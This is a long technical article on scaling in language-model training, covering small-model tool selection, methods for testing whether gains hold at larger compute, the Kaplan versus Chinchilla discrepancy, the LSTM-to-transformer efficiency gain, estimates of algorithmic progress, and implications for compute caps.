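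Qwen3 1.7B solved 56% of problems within ten attempts. With its 32% success rate per attempt, it would have solved 98% if every problem were equally hard, but it almost never gets some problems right, so more attempts at those rarely help. Achieving the ten-attempt scores in practice also requires a way to recognise the correct answer. A program can do this for a Sudoku or for code with good tests. Without such a check, a developer can take the most common answer, but this fails when the model tends to repeat the same mistake. Longer reasoning also can't supply facts that the model never stored.

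### A small specialist for choosing tools

On a narrow task, training can make up for a model's small size without making its answers longer. *Exstill* (2026) cites an estimate by Belcak and colleagues that a 7-billion-parameter model is 10 to 30 times cheaper to serve than one with 70 to 175 billion parameters. They also estimated that small models could handle 40 to 70% of the calls made to large models in three open systems for AI agents.

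One such job is choosing the right software tools for a request. In *Training Small Language Models for Transferable Tool Selection*, Zhou, Magesh and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models to split a request into steps and pick one tool for each step from up to 15 search results. On 2,124 test requests, the models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters chose exactly the right set of tools 37.6%, 40.3% and 41.5% of the time. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, with 402 billion parameters, did so 30.6% of the time with the best of four prompting methods.

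The smallest model has less than a two-hundredth of Maverick's parameters, but the saving in compute is smaller because Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 17 billion parameters per token, ten times as many as the small model. Maverick dates from April 2025. Zhou and colleagues gave it instructions but didn't train it for the task. They also used it to write the small models' training examples, showing it which tools were correct.

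The skill carried over to other collections of tools. Without further training, the 8-billion-parameter model beat Maverick on requests from three other benchmarks, but on a fourth, TaskBench, it scored 72.8% against Maverick's 80.6%. Zhou and colleagues think that splitting TaskBench requests into steps takes some knowledge of the field.

### Reinforcement learning on small models

Zhou and colleagues trained their models first on worked examples and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task and training favours the attempts that succeed. There is some evidence that reinforcement learning helps small models less. Zhu and colleagues found that it brought no significant improvement to Ouro after training on 8.3 million worked examples. They suggest that models this small may have had little left to gain. But they had no larger model for comparison, and Ouro's variable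 number of loops complicated some of the runs.

The tool-selection results show no such pattern. Averaged over the four benchmarks from outside the training set, reinforcement learning added 4.4 points for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, 5.4 for the 4-billion model and 3.6 for the 8-billion model. These models span only a fivefold range of sizes and were tested on one kind of task, so the results don't rule out a disadvantage compared with much larger models.

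Reinforcement learning is harder to start with small models because it needs some successful attempts to learn from. Before any training, the 1.7-billion-parameter model chose the right tools for 0.9% of requests on one benchmark, compared with 11.2% for the 8-billion-parameter model. Even the larger model scored only 35.7% on the main test with reinforcement learning alone, compared with 41.5% when it first trained on worked examples.

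## Testing whether a gain will hold at a larger size

Developers usually test a new training method on models that use at most a thousandth of the compute planned for the final model. The gain they measure may come from a mistake in the small experiment, or it may be real but shrink as compute rises. The following procedure compares the new method with an old one on the same data and reduces both risks.

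1. Tune the old method as hard as the new one, at every size, because a small error in loss can look like a large saving in compute.
2. Train with both methods at several well-separated compute budgets, because a single budget shows no trend. Vary the number of tokens per parameter too, since some methods, such as distillation, help mainly in short training.
3. Compare losses at the end of training, because the leader can change on the way. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with a newer optimiser than Gopher's, and found that its loss dropped below the older one's only about 80% of the way through a run.
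4. Repeat the runs with several random seeds, which set the initial parameters and the order of the data. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter model with three seeds. Its average score on 12 benchmarks had a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, so they treat any gain below about 0.5 points as noise.
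5. Fit the reducible loss of each method against compute, and report the gain with an interval. Use the same floor E for both methods, since the floor depends on the text and not on the method.
6. Write down a prediction for one larger run before training it. A formula with several constants will usually fit the points used to choose them, so only a new point tests it. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, trained a 901-million-parameter model with about three times their previous largest budget, and its loss fell on the trend they had fitted.
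7. Measure training time and memory on the chips that will train the final model. A method can need fewer operations and still take longer, or need so much memory that the developer has to rent more chips.

### How much tuning small models need

Small models are much more sensitive to their hyperparameters than large ones. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) trained transformers with 4 to 268 million parameters, using randomly chosen hyperparameters. It fitted scaling laws to models of up to 34 million parameters and checked them on the larger ones. No scaling law could be seen with 4 or 16 random hyperparameter settings per model size. A rough one could be seen with 64 settings, but an accurate one required 256.

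At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the random settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best possible loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. That margin is wide, roughly 0.3 in loss per token. Even so, all 16 settings in a random search would miss it 27% of the time at the smaller size, but only 0.5% at the larger.

Unequal tuning can therefore create a false trend. If the old method is badly tuned, its losses are too high mainly at small sizes, so the new method's gain starts large and seems to shrink as models grow. Bad tuning of the new method has the opposite effect and makes its gain seem to grow.

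Small models can be tuned thoroughly because each run takes little compute. When the number of tokens grows in proportion to the number of parameters, compute grows with the square of model size. One run with a billion parameters then takes as much compute as 64 runs with 134 million, or 65,536 runs with 4 million.

Lourie and colleagues tested their approach on an old question, whether a transformer's normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside the network in a workable range, should come before or after its other operations. Researchers had taken nearly three years to settle on putting them before ("pre-norm"). In several hundred small runs of each kind, which used as much compute as a handful of billion-parameter runs, pre-norm performed better across the whole range of sizes tested.

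Beyond that range, post-norm eventually overtook pre-norm if each design had its own floor, E, but not if they shared one. Independent samples of small runs also gave very different estimates of E, because small models' losses are too far above the floor to locate it. The researchers already knew which answer the field had reached, so this demonstrates the method but is not a blind test.

### A worked example

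Suppose a developer measures a new method's gain at four compute budgets, each three times the last, from 10¹⁸ to 2.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The gains are 1.40, 1.33, 1.25 and 1.18. A straight line fitted to the natural logarithms of the gains falls by 0.0575 per tripling of compute, so each tripling multiplies the gain by 0.944. The line reaches a gain of 1, where the method stops saving compute, after another 2.9 triplings. That is about 24 times the largest budget tested, or 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Training Chinchilla took about 900 times that much compute.

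This estimate is very sensitive to noise. If loss falls with compute at an exponent of 0.05, an error in the difference between two losses equal to 0.15% of the loss changes the gain by 3%. The table shows how far the break-even point could be from the largest budget tested, assuming the errors in the four gains are independent.

| Standard error of each gain | Equivalent error in loss | Break-even point, 95% interval |
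|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05% | 12 to 59 times the largest budget |
| 3% | 0.15% | 5 to 1,500 times |
| 5% | 0.25% | 2.6 to 140 million times |
| 7% | 0.35% | 1.7 times to no limit |

With errors of 7%, the data do not even rule out a constant gain.

One larger pair of runs would help more than a better fit. At nine times the largest budget tested, the line predicts a gain of 1.05, and with errors of 3% the measured gain should fall between 0.94 and 1.18. If the gain were constant at its average of 1.29, the measured gain would almost certainly be above 1.18.

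Running time on real hardware can matter as much as the trend. If the new method's operations run 10% slower, it needs a gain of 1.10 to break even in time, and the line falls to that level at 3.9 times the largest budget instead of 24 times.

### How Kaplan and colleagues misjudged the best model size

The best-known failure of small-scale testing is a rule for splitting a compute budget between parameters and tokens. Kaplan and colleagues trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and concluded that the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is compute. Hoffmann and colleagues later found an exponent of about 0.5. For a thousandfold increase in compute, the first exponent gives a model 155 times larger and the second gives one 32 times larger.

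In the meantime, several developers trained very large models on little data for their size. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens. Megatron-Turing NLG, with 530 billion parameters, was trained on 270 billion, or about half a token per parameter.

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected the learning-rate schedule, because the earlier experiments used the same long schedule for every run. Porian and colleagues tested this explanation in more than 900 training runs. They reproduced the original result on two datasets, then corrected one thing at a time. The table gives the exponent for the best model size after each correction. Each row keeps the corrections above it, except that the last row returns to a constant learning rate.

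| Correction | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| None (original set-up) | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Count the computation in the last layer | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate decay to each run's length | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimiser for each size, without decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The last layer turns the network's internal numbers into a probability for each possible next token. Leaving this layer out of the count missed about 10% of the computation in the larger models and about 90% in the smallest. The warm-up, the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from near zero, lasted 1.57 billion tokens for every model, and some small models should have finished training before it ended. All models also processed about 524,000 tokens between updates, so a small model trained on its ideal amount of data got only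 a few hundred updates.

All three mistakes distorted the results of small models more than those of large ones, which changed the slope of the fitted line. Learning-rate decay, originally suspected as the cause, made little difference to the exponent. The mistakes were not visible in the plot of loss against compute because poor training made the measured losses too high, the incomplete count made the compute too low, and the two errors nearly cancelled.

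Pearce and Song reached a similar conclusion mostly by calculation in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*. They estimated that a model with N parameters outside its embeddings has a total of about

N + 47,491 · N^(1/3).

The embeddings double the size of a model with 10 million other parameters but add only 1% to one with 10 billion. Pearce and Song put this relation into Hoffmann and colleagues' formula and simulated models of the sizes in the original study. When they left the embeddings out of the count, the exponent was 0.74 to 0.78. They then trained five models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters and got an exponent of 0.49 with the embeddings counted and 0.74 without. They advise researchers to count all parameters and to include a floor in the formula for loss.

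The two explanations give different weight to the counting error, partly because they explain different numbers. Kaplan and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.88, then reduced it to 0.73 by correcting for batch size, the number of tokens processed per update. Pearce and Song explain the 0.73 but did not identify the warm-up problem, which experiments by Porian and colleagues show is a separate cause.

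The mistake wasted more compute as training runs grew. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that Hoffmann and colleagues' formula was correct and calculated how much more compute the older split needs to reach a given loss. The middle column of the table uses their equation, and the last column repeats the calculation with the constants refitted by Besiroglu and colleagues.

| Training compute with the older split (FLOP) | Multiple of the compute needed, published constants | Multiple, refitted constants |
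|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 10²¹ | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 10²² | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| 10²³ | 7.3 | 3.9 |
| 10²⁴ | 18 | 7.8 |

Gundlach and colleagues take 1.3 × 10²² FLOP as a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. At that budget, their figure is 3.7, while the refitted constants give 2.4.

At 10¹⁹ FLOP the older rule gives nearly the right split, so following it at the scale of the original experiments would have wasted almost no compute. With the published constants, each tenfold increase in compute beyond that makes the model about 1.9 times larger relative to the optimum. The optimum is broad, so the first such error wastes little compute, but the errors multiply. The actual waste was probably smaller than the table suggests, since developers did not follow the rule exactly. For example, the rule would have given Gopher about 720 billion parameters instead of 280 billion.

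Kaplan and colleagues noticed that two of their formulas contradicted each other at large scale, because the amount of data grew too slowly to support the predicted loss. They expected their laws to break down by about 10²⁴ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, and conjectured that transformers might reach their best possible performance around that point.

Hoffmann and colleagues predicted that Chinchilla would beat Gopher before they trained it. Its win supports their rule, though they also changed the optimiser, the token list and the mix of data. Their rule also did better in a direct comparison of the two rules at 10²¹ FLOP.

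Their third method put the exponent for model size between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues dispute that interval, and their own fit to much of the same data implies 0.51. An interval that reflects only the scatter of the data points can be very narrow and still miss the right answer, because it doesn't account for mistakes in the fitting or the training.

### Changes to the transformer that did not carry over

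Proposed improvements to the transformer often fail when other researchers test them. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Fedus, Narang and colleagues, 2021) compared more than 40 proposed changes in one shared code base, using models of about 220 million parameters. Most did not meaningfully improve performance, and most of those that did were either minor changes or had been developed in the same code base. Because the study did not vary model size, this suggests that implementation details caused many of the published gains.

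The following year, *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) compared ten architectures, including ordinary transformers and mixture-of-experts models, at sizes from 15 million to 40 billion parameters. The best architecture at one size was not always the best at another.

Zhao and colleagues repeated the 2021 exercise with 19 mostly newer changes, in models with 1.2 billion parameters trained on 23 billion tokens. Six changes scored more than two standard deviations above the baseline. But 19 comparisons give a 62% chance that at least one useless change passes an ordinary 5% test. Only two passed a stricter threshold: Softpick, which sets small attention weights to zero, and HybridNorm, which moves some of the normalisation layers. Softpick's gain was 0.9 percentage points.

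In the next test, at 3 billion parameters, training with HybridNorm broke down between steps 2,800 and 3,500 for all three seeds. HybridNorm uses post-norm in part of each layer, and post-norm is known to become less stable as networks get deeper. The larger model had 28 layers instead of 24.

Seven of the promising changes trained successfully at 3 billion parameters, and all seven still beat the baseline, but their ranking changed. Softpick fell from first to sixth, while a combination of two other changes rose from seventh to first. Zhao and colleagues conclude that tests on the smaller models could show whether a change helps but not which change helps most.

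The evidence that the gains persist is stronger than the evidence that the ranking changes. The gains at 3 billion parameters were 0.9 to 1.7 points, well above the noise measured at the smaller size. The new ranking comes from one run per method, so some of the change may be chance. All seven comparisons also share a single baseline run. The larger models were trained on the same 23 billion tokens, which is about 8 tokens per parameter instead of 19. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of training on fewer tokens per parameter.

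### Why a lower loss may not mean better task scores

Everything so far assumes that the method with the lower loss produces the more useful model. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined an earlier study of 46 tasks and found only 18 (39%) where scores improved predictably as loss fell. On the others, scores got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, were very noisy or showed no trend.

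The text used to measure loss can even reverse a comparison between models. One example compares models trained on two web datasets, C4 and RedPajama, using CoQA, a benchmark of conversational questions. The RedPajama models reached good CoQA scores at a higher loss than the C4 models when loss was measured on C4, but at a lower loss when it was measured on program code.

Results on the same task can also differ between studies. On a test of common-sense questions, scores rose smoothly in one study but went up and down in another, which offered fewer answer choices.

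Two of the three researchers have since narrowed the problem. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues argue that a developer comparing methods doesn't have to predict scores. If the training data is the same, they write, models with equal loss have equal abilities, so the method that reaches each loss with less compute is better. They cite earlier work for the link between loss and abilities, and confirmed it for pre-norm and post-norm models on a few easy benchmarks. The argument doesn't cover changes to the data, so choosing data with small models is a harder problem.

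Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that the rule has exceptions even with fixed data. The table shows three changes that made their 1.2-billion-parameter model worse.

| Change | What it alters | Increase in loss | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid Attention | weights on earlier tokens | 2.4% | −16.1 points |
| SSMax | weights on earlier tokens | 3.0% | −6.2 points |
| AttnRes | connections between layers | 13% | −6.1 points |

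AttnRes had the largest rise in loss, but task scores fell far more with Sigmoid Attention, whose loss rose much less. This is possibly because some tasks require the model to pick out a single earlier word, a skill that has little effect on average loss. A developer who changes attention should therefore check task scores as well as loss, using tasks easy enough for small models to score above chance.

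### Rejecting a method too early

Small tests can also lead a developer to drop a method that would have done better at full size. Suppose the old method's reducible loss falls with an exponent of 0.05 and the new one's with 0.055, but the new method is behind in a test at 10¹⁸ FLOP, with a gain of 0.8. It would break even at about 12 times that budget and reach a gain of 2.8 at 10²⁴ FLOP.

Gundlach and colleagues warn that such methods may exist and that researchers without large budgets would have trouble finding them. In a milder case, Porian and colleagues found that lowering the learning rate during training helped more as compute rose.

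Some of the changes that Zhao and colleagues found harmful may belong in this group. AttnRes and another method, HyperConnections, improved much larger mixture-of-experts models in their inventors' tests. Zhao and colleagues also left out part of the original HyperConnections design, and they trained every model with the same settings to keep differences in tuning out of the comparison. This fairly tests whether a change works when a developer adds it to an existing recipe without retuning, but it makes a method that needs a different learning rate look worse than it is.

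A gain below 1 in small models is therefore not enough reason to drop a method. If the gain is clearly rising with model size, the method is worth a pair of runs at the next size, which take little compute compared with what it might save later. But the rise has to be larger than the noise, because random errors alone will make about half of all methods with a constant gain appear to improve with scale.

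## The change from LSTMs to transformers, and how much past progress depended on scale

The switch from LSTMs to transformers is the best-documented case of a gain that grows with compute. Gundlach and colleagues measured this gain in small models, then argued that most of the efficiency gains in language-model training between 2012 and 2023 came from two changes that help mainly at large scale.

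Commentators often quote the November 2025 version of the paper, which has since been revised. Forethought, for example, cites a 91-fold gain from the transformer at 2017 training budgets and a 21,400-fold gain from all changes together. The latest version gives 77-fold and 3,360-fold. The older total runs to 2025, but the newer one stops at 2023.

### How the experiment worked

Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs with up to 20.5 million parameters, and early-style and modern transformers with up to 29 million, on the same web text. They trained each model on 40 tokens per parameter, twice the usual compute-optimal ratio, so every run went past the point where a larger model would have used the compute better. For each design, they took the lowest loss any run reached at each level of compute, subtracted a floor of 1.9 and fitted a power law.

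They tuned all the designs the same way. At each of 11 sizes, they tried eight learning rates in short runs with 5% of the compute-optimal number of tokens, then fitted a curve to the best rates. The LSTM followed a strong recipe from 2017, but without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. One LSTM reached a loss of 5.9 without dropout and 6.5 with it, so keeping dropout would have exaggerated the transformer's advantage.

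The fitted exponents are 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern transformer, so every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies its lead by about 2.4. The lead rises from 7.9 times to 29 times, and to an extrapolated 77 times at 2017 budgets. Gundlach and colleagues cite two earlier estimates for the switch from LSTMs to transformers, 60 times and 20 to 50 times, and a study of speech models in which transformers improved faster with scale than LSTMs did.

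The early and modern transformers differ in their activation function (the non-linear step inside each layer), normalisation, encoding of word positions and learning-rate schedule. The early design's exponent was 0.089, so these four changes together seem to save about the same fraction of compute at every size tested.

### Why LSTMs fall further behind

The most likely reason is the LSTM's fixed-size memory. A layer of width h carries 2h numbers from one token to the next and has about 8h² parameters, so doubling its memory requires four times as many parameters. Small models of either kind predict mainly from the last few words, and a small memory is enough for that. Once a larger model has learned these short-range patterns, more of its remaining error comes from predictions that need earlier text, which an LSTM has mostly lost.

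The 2020 comparison by Kaplan and colleagues fits this explanation. Their LSTMs stopped benefiting from more context after fewer than 100 tokens, while the transformers kept improving.

Memory may not fully explain the gap in the newer experiment, though. Gundlach and colleagues used passages of only 128 tokens, and they trained the LSTM by passing error signals back through only 32 tokens at a time, so it had little chance to learn to remember anything for longer.

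The networks also differed in shape. The transformers gained layers as they got wider, up to 16, while the LSTMs had one layer at every size. The largest LSTM has a width of 384 and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so its embedding table takes up 19.3 million of its 20.5 million parameters and leaves 1.2 million for the recurrent layer. The largest transformer has about 16 million parameters outside its embedding table. Some of the transformer's advantage could therefore come from depth. Gundlach and colleagues tried LSTMs with two layers, which performed worse at every size and had a lower exponent. That makes depth a less likely explanation, but it doesn't show how a well-tuned deep LSTM would scale.

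### Why separate gains don't multiply

Gundlach and colleagues measured the smaller changes by varying one component at a time in a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters and comparing the compute each version needed to reach a total loss of 5.3.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalisation before each operation instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimiser instead of plain gradient descent (SGD) | 1.67 |
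| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU activation function | 1.17 |
| Different learning-rate schedule | less than 1.05 |

The four changes between the early and modern transformers have separate gains that multiply to 3.55, but together they gave a gain of 1.33. For the whole path from the LSTM to the modern transformer, the product is 21.7 and the measured gain is 7.9. Dividing each of these totals by the matching figure for the four changes leaves about 6, so nearly all of the shortfall comes from those small improvements and not from the switch to transformers.

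Gundlach and colleagues compare removing one component from a modern transformer to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine would run worse than it did in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved. Removing the component may exaggerate its value in the same way. Two changes may also fix the same weakness, in which case making one reduces the gain from the other.

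The size of the shortfall is uncertain. The figure of 1.33 comes from the fitted curves, but when Gundlach and colleagues compared individual training runs instead, the four changes together gave 2.7, much closer to 3.55.

### Reconstructing progress from 2012 to 2023

These gains are far too small to explain earlier estimates of progress. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper from the research group Epoch AI, analysed 231 language models. According to Gundlach and colleagues, its results imply that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues measured a gain of 7.9 times. Multiplying this by rough estimates from other papers for mixture-of-experts models (2 times), better data (3 times) and better token lists (1.6 times) gives a total of only about 76 times.

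They suggest that most of the missing factor of 290 comes from scale. To test this, they extrapolated their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the compute budget they use for a notable model in 2023.

| Change | Gain at 2023 budgets | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better split between parameters and tokens | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else, including 2 for mixture-of-experts models | 2.6 | 12% |
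| All changes | 3,360 | 100% |

The shares are calculated with logarithms because the gains multiply. If two changes each gave a 10-fold gain, the total would be 100-fold and each would account for half. The first two rows are the scale-dependent changes, and together they give a gain of about 1,309-fold, or 88% of the total on the logarithmic scale. The second row is the correction of the flawed rule for choosing model size.

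At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same reconstruction gives a total algorithmic gain of only about 20-fold. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a 32-fold gain to a decade of better hardware, so for very small models, algorithms may have improved less than chips did.

A 6.5-fold gap remains between 3,360 and 22,000. Better data, better token lists, many small improvements or an error in the exponents could each explain some of it. The comparison is also loose, because Gundlach and colleagues give the earlier estimate as 2.83 times a year, which compounds to about 93,000 over 11 years, not 22,000. That would make the gap 28-fold.

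### How reliable the extrapolation is

The fits start at 10¹⁶ FLOP, and the largest LSTM used only about 10¹⁷ (by the rule C ≈ 6ND), so the LSTM's exponent was estimated over a tenfold range of compute. To match a transformer trained at the 2023 budget, an LSTM would need about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than 100 million times as much as the largest one in the experiment. Even the 29-fold gain, at a reducible loss of 2.5, is slightly outside the data, because an LSTM would need nearly 10¹⁸ FLOP to reach that loss, according to the fitted formula.

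In a later newsletter essay, Epoch AI makes a similar objection to the paper's first version and adds that the degree of scale dependence might change with scale. The slope could be different for very large LSTMs because the embedding table would be a small part of them, whereas it makes up most of the LSTMs in the experiment.

The formal error bars on the exponents are at most 0.001, but they reflect only the scatter of points around the line. Changing the exponent gap by 25% gives a total between 485 and 35,860 if the curves keep their measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP, or between 17 and 2.16 million if the coefficients stay fixed instead. The wider range is less informative because it includes curves that contradict the losses measured in the experiment. In all these variations, the two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the progress.

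Tuning is a more serious problem than the fit. Gundlach and colleagues found very little research on how to scale LSTMs, and they accept that better hyperparameters could narrow the gap or change the exponent. A 2025 study found settings that let plain gradient descent nearly match Adam on transformers, though researchers had long believed it was much worse. The LSTM learning rates also come from runs with a small fraction of the normal training data, and the best rate for a short run may not be best for a long one.

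The experiment tests the kind of LSTM in use before 2017, without later variants such as xLSTM. This is the right choice for reconstructing history, but it provides little evidence about the best recurrent network researchers could build today. The reconstruction also leaves out reinforcement learning and everything else introduced after 2023. It treats the gain from mixture-of-experts models as constant, though later work suggests that this gain grows with compute, which would make the scale-dependent share of past progress larger.

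There is good evidence that transformers improve relative to LSTMs as compute rises, since separate studies of text and speech agree. The total of 3,360 is a rough illustration of how much such a trend could explain.

### Why the rate of progress depends on the baseline

Mixture-of-experts transformers gain 63% a year in efficiency relative to an LSTM, entirely because training budgets grow by a factor of about 4.1 each year. The same models are always twice as efficient as a dense transformer, so their rate of progress is zero when measured against that baseline.

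If training budgets stopped growing, the transformer's gain over the LSTM would stop rising too. A forecast that treats 63% a year as the rate of invention would miss this and predict continued progress.

### Estimates from 3 to 60 times a year

Published rates of algorithmic progress differ partly because they measure different things.

| Source | Yearly fall in compute needed | What it measures |
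|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI (2024) | 3 times (1.5 to 64) | reaching a given pretraining loss |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6 times (1 to 50) | reaching a given score on a scale built from many benchmarks |
| Scher (2025) | 16 times (median) | matching a level that an earlier model has already reached |

The estimate of 3× a year comes from a statistical model that separates the effects of release date, model size and data. The statistical model assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, which is false. According to Epoch AI, Parker Whitfill argues that correcting for this could make the estimated rate much faster or up to nine times slower.

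Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. They then assumed that

capability = k · ln(training compute) + b,

where k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated k from three families of Llama models, each trained with one recipe at four sizes, and got an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Compute could therefore fall by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year without any loss of capability.

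The result depends heavily on k. The first two Llama families give rates of 5 and 4 times a year, while Llama 3.1, where extra compute seems to help less, gives 20. The method also assumes that k is the same for old and new algorithms, which rules out scale-dependent gains. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this and say they lack the data to test the assumption.

The highest estimates of algorithmic progress measure how quickly later developers catch up. A researcher finds the first model to reach a given capability level, then tracks how much less compute later models need to reach it. Epoch AI reports a median estimate from Scher of a 16-fold reduction a year. Scher's overall best guess was 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. The LessWrong post *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* gives a higher figure in its title. One commenter there calculated 16-fold to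 26-fold yearly reductions for several capability levels and considered even those overestimates, because later models have had more reasoning training and more tuning towards benchmarks.

Catching up is also easier than reaching a level first, because a developer can train on a stronger model's outputs. The compute used for the stronger model is usually left out of the count. Chance also has a large effect, because there are few models at each level to compare. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from that pair alone would give an efficiency gain of 5¹², or about 240 million times, per year.

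Epoch AI's best guess from these estimates is that training as a whole, including the stages after pretraining, becomes 10 times more efficient each year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50 times. It finds this rate hard to explain. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold gain each year would make DeepSeek-V3's training nearly a million times more efficient, yet the two designs are fairly similar. Epoch AI suggests two explanations, which are better data and a few scale-dependent changes applied to ever larger training budgets.

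### What Anthropic has disclosed

Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the statement, Kaplan considers total training compute a much worse guide to a model's abilities than pretraining loss. He also thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in any single run, even with no limit on the speed of its internal research.

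"Dominated" does not specify a share of progress. The essay *My picture of the present in AI* offers a guess that algorithms account for perhaps 60% or 80% of overall AI progress. That is compatible with Kaplan's view, but neither is a measurement.

Kaplan's statement covers more than the reconstruction because it includes gains that pretraining loss doesn't measure. 机器之心 reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, 0.279, but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. The improvement came after pretraining, mostly from reinforcement learning.

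Algorithms whose benefits depend on scale explain less of the recent progress if individual training runs have not grown much. Epoch AI noticed that models had improved over a year in which training compute barely rose, and considered better data a more natural explanation.

A model with a small final training run may still have taken a lot of compute to develop. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since developers need it for experiments, reinforcement learning and synthetic data (training text generated by other models). If a larger model generates that text, the final run's FLOP count may leave out the compute used to generate it.

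### Developers with little compute

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has helped large developers more than small ones, since some gains grow with scale. In the reconstruction, better algorithms have made training about 20 times as efficient at 10¹⁶ FLOP and 3,360 times as efficient at the compute budgets of 2023.

The contrast is less stark for a small developer today, because 10¹⁶ FLOP is a tiny amount of compute. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second does that many in 25 seconds and about 10²¹ in a month. By the same fitted curves, the transformer's lead over the LSTM would exceed a factor of 1,000 at 10²¹ FLOP. A small developer is therefore more likely to miss out on newer methods that help only in much larger runs.

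Small runs are also unlikely to reveal such methods, but small developers can still adopt methods that large developers publish, or distill and prune open models. Before relying on a published gain, they should check how large it is at their own budget.

### Caps on training runs

Some proposals to slow the development of dangerous AI would limit the compute in any single training run. Forethought discusses a draft international agreement with a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. The agreement's drafters assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, so they also want to restrict research on algorithms, a measure they admit is controversial.

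If most past efficiency gains needed growing compute budgets, a cap on training compute would hold for longer than the assumption of threefold yearly gains implies. Using the paper's older figures, Forethought estimates that efficiency at a fixed 10¹⁸ FLOP rose 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. At that rate, a capped run after five years would match a run using about 25 times as much compute today, compared with 243 times if efficiency tripled every year. Most of the 155-fold gain came from the switch to transformers, so without another change of that size, progress under a cap might be slower still.

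Better data is the main reason to doubt this. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models with the recipes and datasets of 2019 to 2025, a period that began after the switch to transformers. They found that at 10¹⁹ FLOP, data improved efficiency 12-fold and model changes improved it 3.7-fold. If these gains multiply, efficiency at a fixed budget also doubled about every 13 months.

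Scale dependence could make it harder to slow algorithmic progress while training runs keep growing. Forethought cites a proposal, AI 2040, to raise the largest runs from 10²⁶ FLOP to 10³² by 2035 while slowing algorithmic progress. Larger runs make a scale-dependent method easier to notice, because even a poor version of it beats a well-tuned older method. If nobody had discovered the transformer by 2026, a badly built one might still be 100 times more efficient than an LSTM, and somebody would probably find it. Larger runs could also make new methods worthwhile.

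The same possibility makes it harder to predict progress after compute stops growing. Past progress at a fixed budget was slower than the headline rates, which is a reason to expect slow progress in future. But the methods that become useful at 10³² FLOP may be more numerous or more powerful than those available now, so Forethought thinks the estimate could reasonably move in either direction.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, considers what happens if AI systems take over AI research while the supply of chips stays nearly constant. Scale-dependent gains would then make progress slower than past rates suggest, but Davidson expects the difference to be small, because AI companies probably compare each new model with the previous year's algorithms, and compute may only triple in that year. In his hypothetical example, the new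 algorithms appear to be about 3.3 times more efficient in the larger run, and would be 2.5 times more efficient at the old compute budget.

The exponents measured by Gundlach and colleagues can be used for a harsher test. If each year's algorithms had an advantage over the previous year's that grew with scale as fast as the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, tripling the compute would multiply the measured gain by about 1.5. A true gain of 2.5 times would look like 3.8. This supports Davidson's view of year-to-year comparisons, but it doesn't justify estimates that use an LSTM as the baseline for a decade of growing compute. It also doesn't show that researchers would find as many good methods without access to larger runs.

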